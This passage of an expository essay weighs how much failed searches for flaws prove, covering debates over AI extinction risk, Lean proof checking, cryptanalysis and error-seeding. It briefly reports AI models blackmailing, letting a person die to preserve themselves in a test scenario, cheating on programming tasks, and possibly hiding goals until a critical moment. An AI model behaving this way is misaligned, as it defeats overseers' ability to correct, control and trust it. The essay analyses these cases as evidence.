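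This last reply could be true, but it makes the case harder to test. If both safe and dangerous systems behave well until the critical moment, we can't use good behaviour before then to tell them apart. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, whose writer shares Barnett and colleagues' optimism about gradual improvement, points out that an argument can be unfalsifiable and still be right. A reader's view will then depend largely on how likely they already thought catastrophe was and how much they trust theory.

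Yudkowsky and Soares do cite cases of AI misbehaviour as evidence, saying that these are just what their theory predicts. To be consistent, they must also count good behaviour as at least slight evidence against it. But the two kinds of evidence can differ greatly in strength. Suppose a safe system misbehaves in one test in 1,000 and a dangerous one in one test in 100. One case of misbehaviour then favours the system being dangerous by a factor of 10, while one good result favours it being safe by a factor of only about 1.01.

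If the tests were independent, 500 good results in a row would multiply the odds that the system is safe by about 90. But a system that hid its goals in one test would probably hide them in the next, so a million friendly conversations may be little better evidence of safety than a few. Barnett and colleagues would say that hidden goals are too unlikely in the first place for this to matter.

A comment under a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues said that years earlier Yudkowsky had anticipated the demand for empirical evidence. He had answered this objection in advance, and anyone making a theoretical argument about the future would expect it.

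### Eight weeks of argument

The critics and defenders discussed so far mostly wrote for readers. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought the two sides together in an adversarial collaboration, where people who disagree work jointly on the question that divides them. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes what happened.

The project included 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were specialists. The worried participants were all specialists. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, talked online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would change their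 minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Group | Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% |

"Catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The groups moved slightly closer together, but many participants said that the arguments weren't the reason. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three mentioned that politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Moving from the sceptics' final estimate to the worried group's would still require evidence about 200 times more likely to appear if a catastrophe was coming than if it wasn't.

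Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both also expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed more about what would follow. When asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median estimate of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. The sceptics thought there was a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, and the worried group said 40%.

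The sceptics tended to distrust arguments with many steps and to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried participants gave more weight to theory and to humans' record of driving less intelligent species to extinction. These are opinions about what kind of argument to trust, so another argument of the same kind was unlikely to change them.

Both of Armstrong's principles apply to this result. Able sceptics spent 80 hours on the case and produced no objection that made the worried group abandon it. That is some evidence for the case, but the worried group's failure to convince the sceptics is some evidence against it. How much either failure matters depends on how often such people change their minds when they are wrong.

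Debate between people who disagree may not change their minds very often. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither side materially changed the other's views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on various subjects whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

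Suppose stubborn sceptics would be persuaded 30% of the time if the case was sound and 10% of the time if it was flawed. They would then be only about 1.3 times as likely to stay unconvinced by a flawed case as by a sound one. The same calculation applies to the worried group's response to the sceptics' objections. The collaboration had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so it can't show how a more typical group would respond.

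Newcomers are easier to persuade. Soares and Greg Kestin, a physicist, surveyed people before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares gave a 13-minute talk about the book and then answered Kestin's objections. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the risk if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

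The experts may have noticed problems that newcomers missed, or they may already have taken the arguments into account. They had started with estimates similar to everyone else's, so they hadn't rejected the case. The newcomers' confidence also rose the most. But the audience had chosen to attend, Soares both gave the talk and helped write the study, and nobody gave a comparable talk on the other side. The same AI system could raise or lower people's belief in conspiracy theories by similar amounts, so a reassuring speaker might have moved the newcomers just as far in the other direction.

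### Arguments for reassurance

People who think AI will probably be safe also have to show that critics have tested their arguments. One commenter on Armstrong's essay treated safety as the claim that needs defending. The commenter thought it would be difficult to make a convincing argument for safety, because it would have to describe a very probable way for people and machines to develop together indefinitely.

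The reasoning of Barnett and colleagues can also be set out as a chain of four steps: AI will become powerful gradually, dangerous tendencies will appear while systems are still weak, developers will notice these tendencies, and developers will remove them rather than teach the systems to hide them. If each step has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there is a 41% chance that all four are true. This doesn't make catastrophe 59% likely, because things could go well in other ways. But a reader who finds each step plausible can overestimate the probability that all four are true just as easily as Trammell's believers can overestimate theirs.

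Trammell's filter applies here too. Someone who finds the first reassuring argument convincing has little reason to study the second, so many people who feel reassured have never tested the later steps. Those who do write reassuring arguments may have other motives. Mechanize's founders, for example, would find it inconvenient if AI progress had to stop, while MIRI's staff have built their careers on the opposite view. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they are reasons to want criticism from people with less at stake.

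Reassuring theories can also accommodate awkward evidence. When AI systems blackmail or cheat, Barnett and colleagues say this is human behaviour and so doesn't support the theory of alien goals. When strange inputs designed to break the systems make them behave in ways no human would, Barnett and colleagues say future systems are unlikely to face such inputs. Both replies may be right. But an AI with ordinary human selfishness and far more power than any human could also be dangerous, so showing that its faults are human doesn't show that it is safe.

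### Behaviour and forecasts

In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics were seldom persuaded by theory but said they would change their estimates if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. If not, the worried participants would become less worried. The answer should close only about 5% of the gap between two typical opponents, narrowing it from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

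Yudkowsky and Soares list relevant behaviour that AI models have already shown, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, several models choosing to let a person die to save themselves in a scenario Anthropic had invented, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues accept that these things happened but dispute what they mean, so an outsider can use them as evidence without first deciding who has the better reply. These incidents make it harder to claim that training always produces the behaviour developers want, but they don't show that a more capable system would try to take over.

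Forecasts provide another check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants in the larger tournament on 38 questions that were settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, so this record gives no reason to prefer either group's view of the longer term. AI has sometimes advanced much faster than forecasters expected. Kestin and Soares note that it became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021. This counts against a slow timetable like the sceptics', but we can infer little from it about what goals a very capable AI would have.

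Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration will have answers by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if it turns out to be right about 2030.

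## When is failing to find a hole strong evidence?

Nobody knows how likely the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were to find a hole in the case for AI risk if there was one. We know much more about this for mathematical proofs, because a computer can check every step. In some other fields, people can at least estimate how much their searches miss.

### A conjecture with two proofs

In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about polynomials. If it was true, a quantum computer could not answer a yes-or-no question about a long random string of bits with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer would need.

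Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a 19-page proof in 2019. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson describes working through all of it, taking some background facts on trust. He understood it reasonably well and thought it was great. Another mathematician, Paata Ivanishvili, then found what looked like a fatal flaw in one of its lemmas, and Keller and Klein withdrew the paper.

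In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced another proof. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and a program called Lean accepted it. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he hadn't yet understood this proof but believed it because Lean had accepted it and other experts had already read and understood it.

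To use Lean, a proof assistant, someone writes a theorem and its proof as computer code, in far more detail than a journal would publish. A program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. The kernel checks only the finished steps, so it doesn't matter if a person or an AI system found the proof by guesswork.

A human referee gets tired, skips steps that look routine and may trust a famous author. The kernel checks every line equally thoroughly and rejects the proof if a single step is wrong. Length is therefore much less of a problem than it was for the judges of obfuscated arguments. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack balls, took about 20 years of human work and had about 500,000 lines.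 Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, has 13 million lines, and AI wrote it in 11 days.

The kernel also rejects any proof with a gap, including many that mathematicians would rightly accept. So when it accepts a proof, that is very strong evidence that the steps are valid, but a rejection is only weak evidence about whether the idea behind the proof is good.

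### Two bugs that lined up

The kernel detects nearly all invalid steps, but it can miss some because it is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1.

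In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition, and the disproof's error was in that part. The disproof also passed a slightly old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel that did check that part but had an unrelated bug. Three days after Kumar published the disproof, another user reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. The developers posted a fix within an hour of that report.

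If two kernels each missed one invalid proof in 1,000, independently, both would miss only one in a million. But that rate assumes proofs are submitted at random, and an author trying to get past both kernels can search for proofs that both miss. The author needs only one, and a capable AI system can try a great many. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones and recommends checking them with several kernels.

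Since October 2026, Lean has come with four extra kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that one of them has a formal proof of consistency, which should rule out programming mistakes in its checking procedure. The compiler that turns this kernel into a program could still have a bug, so the developers also produced a version in another programming language.

### The wrong theorem

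A kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version looks right at first glance, but it is false because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, including zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

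Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would come to light. A misstatement that is easier to prove than the real theorem is worse. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated it using Lean's subtraction, which never goes below zero. Because 3 + 3 − 20 is then 0, the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20, and for every other even number from 6 up. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. Of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested, 3 + 3 gave the right total for only one.

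Honest mismatches are common too. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard says that in about 38 of the 290 cases with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Some mismatches are harmless. That month OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that a certain kind of logic puzzle takes exponentially long to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean code proves a slightly slower running time than its paper does, but one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

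Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, but not always. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite groups, and its Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that an AI system proved it. A mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove.

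Suppose a new proof has a 50% chance of being sound, a 48% chance of containing an invalid step, and a 2% chance of being a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose also that the kernel misses one invalid step in 10,000. If it accepts the proof, the chance that the proof is sound rises to 96%. The chance of an invalid step falls below 0.01%, while the chance of a wrong statement nearly doubles, to about 4%. Almost all the remaining risk is in the statement, so further checking would be more useful there than on the steps.

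The check also covers only the formal proof, which can differ from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and finds that the two don't correspond. This doesn't make the theorem false, because the formal proof doesn't depend on the written one. But it means that Lean's check doesn't show whether the written argument is sound.

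Outside mathematics, most doubts about an argument are about its premises. Someone could write the case for AI risk in Lean, with claims such as "capable systems will pursue goals" as assumptions, and the kernel would confirm that the conclusion follows from them. Sceptics would learn very little, because few of them dispute the logic.

### Ciphers that nobody has broken

Cryptographers can't usually prove that a cipher is secure, so they rely on people trying to break it. In 1998 Bruce Schneier warned amateur designers that even the least skilled of them can invent a cipher they can't break themselves. People now call this Schneier's law. Like the author who revises until readers find nothing, designers fix every weakness they notice, so the only ones left are those they can't see.

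Schneier thought the only good evidence that a cipher is secure was years of analysis by the best cryptographers. Outsiders know attacks that the designer doesn't, and they gain a reputation, and sometimes a prize, by breaking the cipher. A successful attack is also easy to recognise, because the attacker can read a secret message. Critics of a philosophical argument have no such way to show that they have refuted it.

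The American standards agency NIST has run a public competition since 2016 for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein found that attackers had broken 48% of the 69 first-round systems by the end of 2023, meaning that at least one proposed version of each was weaker than the competition required. Of the 48 systems that survived the first round unbroken, which lasted about a year, attackers later broke 25%. Surviving a year of public attack was therefore evidence of security, but not proof.

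One of these was SIKE, which relied on the difficulty of finding a path between two mathematical curves. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the underlying method in 2011, and specialists studied it for 11 years. Microsoft offered $50,000 for breaking a small version. In July 2022 NIST chose SIKE for further study as a possible standard. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a secret key in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor.

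Their attack used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997, 14 years before anyone proposed the method. Few of the cryptographers who studied SIKE knew this part of geometry, so most of them shared a blind spot. People who counted only the years without a break would also have missed a warning from 2017, when Christophe Petit attacked unusual variants of the method using the kind of extra information that SIKE published about its secret path.

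### Two hypotheses about speed

Computer scientists rely on failed searches too. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps for n numbers, so doubling the list quadruples the work. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard method takes about n³ steps for n points. Decades of work produced only small savings that left the exponents at 2 and 3, and researchers came to assume that no method could lower them.

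In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why people believed that 3SUM has no fast method. His first reason was that many people had looked for one and failed. He wished a deeper theorem supported the belief, but none did, and his remaining reason was his own opinion. There were also 15 to 20 problems so closely linked to 3SUM that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Failures on each of these problems therefore seemed to support the same hypothesis.

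In February 2026, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, including Virginia Vassilevska Williams, called the 3SUM hypothesis a long-standing barrier in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*. Eight months later, Josh Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which lowers the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and for all-pairs shortest paths from 3 to 2.9995. An Anthropic model discovered the method, Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it, and Lean accepted the main results.

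The main ingredients were more than 40 years old. The method adapts a 1982 algorithm by Don Coppersmith for multiplying tables of numbers, which uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage had published in 1981. Coppersmith's paper contains two algorithms. The previous fastest method for shortest paths was built on the first, but the new method needs the second. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches with other identities, without success.

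Vassilevska Williams later gave two publicly available Claude models her student's 2023 notes on this approach, together with Coppersmith's paper. Each model found the faster method in about an hour. Without the notes, both failed three times at the first step. So people had found the right approach, tried it on a few identities and put it aside. They hadn't spent the decades without a faster method working on the most promising idea.

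Believing a hypothesis also gives people a reason to stop testing it. Novaknown reports that Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assumed the exponential time hypothesis or a stronger one. Assuming a hypothesis doesn't involve searching for a way to refute it, so this number mostly measures how much depended on the hypothesis.

Decades of failed searches were decent evidence that nobody would easily find a much faster method, and so far nobody has. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would by itself save only about 1% of the steps. But the failures were poor evidence that the exponent couldn't be lowered at all. Gasarch suggests a replacement conjecture with an exponent of 1.5 for 3SUM, and jokes that it may last only until AI finds a method with 1.499999.

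Finding a faster method refutes a claim that none exists, but nobody knows how to prove such a claim for 3SUM. The hypotheses of this kind that get settled will therefore mostly be the false ones, so they aren't good evidence that most such beliefs are false. Gasarch notes that another of his favourite assumptions, the unique games conjecture, turned out to be true, and so did the one by Aaronson and Ambainis.

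### A proof that few people can read

In August 2012 the Japanese mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers, about 500 pages long in total, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c. In 3 + 125 = 128, however, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is only 30. The conjecture says, roughly, that products so far below c are very rare.

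Mochizuki had spent many years building his own theory, with its own vocabulary, and readers had to master his earlier work first. For several years nobody published a serious objection. This was weak evidence that the argument was sound, because very few people had read far enough to find a hole. Many who tried said they couldn't follow the argument. Readers who can't follow a step haven't checked it for holes, so their failure to find one isn't evidence that the step is sound.

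In March 2018 two German specialists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that the argument for one result, Corollary 3.12, had a gap too serious to fix with small changes. Mochizuki answered that they had oversimplified his theory by treating different objects as the same. His own institute's journal accepted the papers in 2020, though he took no part in the decision, and printed them in 2021. In 2023 a Japanese businessman offered $1 million for a published paper showing a fundamental flaw in the theory.

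An outsider sees two small groups of experts, each saying that the other has misunderstood. Most number theorists who have commented side with Scholze and Stix or say they haven't seen a convincing proof, but many of them haven't studied the papers in detail. Their opinions partly repeat Scholze and Stix's, so they shouldn't count as separate searches for a hole.

Another mathematician, Kirti Joshi, announced in 2024 that he had found a way to complete the proof, but both Scholze and Mochizuki rejected his work. In 2025 Mochizuki expressed hope that Lean could settle the dispute, which was still open at the end of that year. With Lean, critics would no longer have to convince anyone that Corollary 3.12 has a gap, because Mochizuki's side would have to supply every step. A successful check would be close to decisive, once people had confirmed that the theorem was stated correctly in Lean.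 A failed attempt would be weaker evidence, since formalising an unfamiliar theory is hard even when it is correct. But the easier it becomes to formalise proofs that everyone accepts, the more a long failure to formalise this one would count against it.

### Planting errors in your own reading

Few readers have a kernel or a worldwide community of attackers, but they can measure their own detection rate. The simplest way is to ask a colleague to plant errors in a text like the ones they usually read, as medical journals did to test their reviewers. A reader who finds 6 of 10 has a detection rate of about 0.6, the same as the 2025 AI checker. If that reader then finds nothing in a similar text, the likelihood ratio is 2.5 in favor of soundness, assuming no false alarms.

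In the early 1970s the computer scientist Harlan Mills suggested planting errors in software to estimate how many real ones remained. Suppose you plant 10 errors, then find 6 of them along with 3 real ones. If you catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, there were about 5 real errors, so about 2 remain.

Ten errors are too few for a precise answer. Someone who finds 6 of 10 could easily have a true rate anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.88, which gives a ratio between 1.4 and 8. Planting 50 errors across several texts would narrow that range a good deal. The colleague should also include some clean texts to measure false alarms. If you object to 3 clean texts out of 10, the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.75.

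The method assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. A wrong number or a reversed conclusion is easy to plant but often easy to spot. An omission is harder to imitate, though a colleague can delete an important qualification and see whether you notice. The colleague also can't plant a mistake that neither of you would recognise as one.

People also search harder when they expect to find something. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, a task modelled on airport security. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A reader who knows that a text contains ten errors may therefore do much better than in normal reading. A better test is to slip an occasional altered text into normal reading without warning, as airports do when they project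 images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens.

### Comparing two reviewers

Another method needs no planted errors. Two reviewers read the same text separately and compare their lists. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If the second reviewer's 10 flaws are half of the total, the total is 20. The general formula is

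estimated total = (first reviewer's count × second reviewer's count) / number in common

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain unseen. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count how many in the next catch are marked. Engineers at Bell Labs applied it to software designs in 1992.

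With numbers this small the true total could easily be 16 or 25. The estimate also depends on four assumptions:

- **The reviewers work separately.** If they talk first, their lists will overlap more and the estimated total will be too low.
- **They look for the same things.** If one checks the statistics and the other the history, their lists will hardly overlap, and the estimate will be too high. With only one flaw in common, it would be 120.
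- **The flaws are real.** If two of the unshared flaws on each list are false alarms, the counts become 10 and 8, the estimated total falls to about 13, and only one or two flaws remain.
- **All flaws are about equally easy to find.** Obvious flaws end up on both lists and subtle ones on neither, which makes the estimate too low.

The last assumption fails most often, and you can't tell from the lists when it does. If the text had another 20 flaws that neither reviewer could see, the counts would still be 12, 10 and 6, and the formula would still give a total of 20. The true total would be 40, with 24 flaws still unfound. A third reviewer with different training can help check this. If that reviewer finds many flaws the others missed, the estimate was too low.

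Capture-recapture also gives no estimate when both reviewers find nothing, because the formula then divides zero by zero, so the reviewers have to measure their detection rates on other texts first. Suppose the same two people, with rates of 60% and 50%, find no hole in a new argument of the same kind. If their misses are independent and they raise no false alarms, they would both miss a given flaw 20% of the time. Finding nothing is then five times as likely if the argument is sound as if it has a flaw, which raises confidence that it is sound from 50% to 83%. If half of all flaws are invisible to both, as in the text with 40, they would both miss a given flaw 60% of the time, and confidence would rise only to about 63%.
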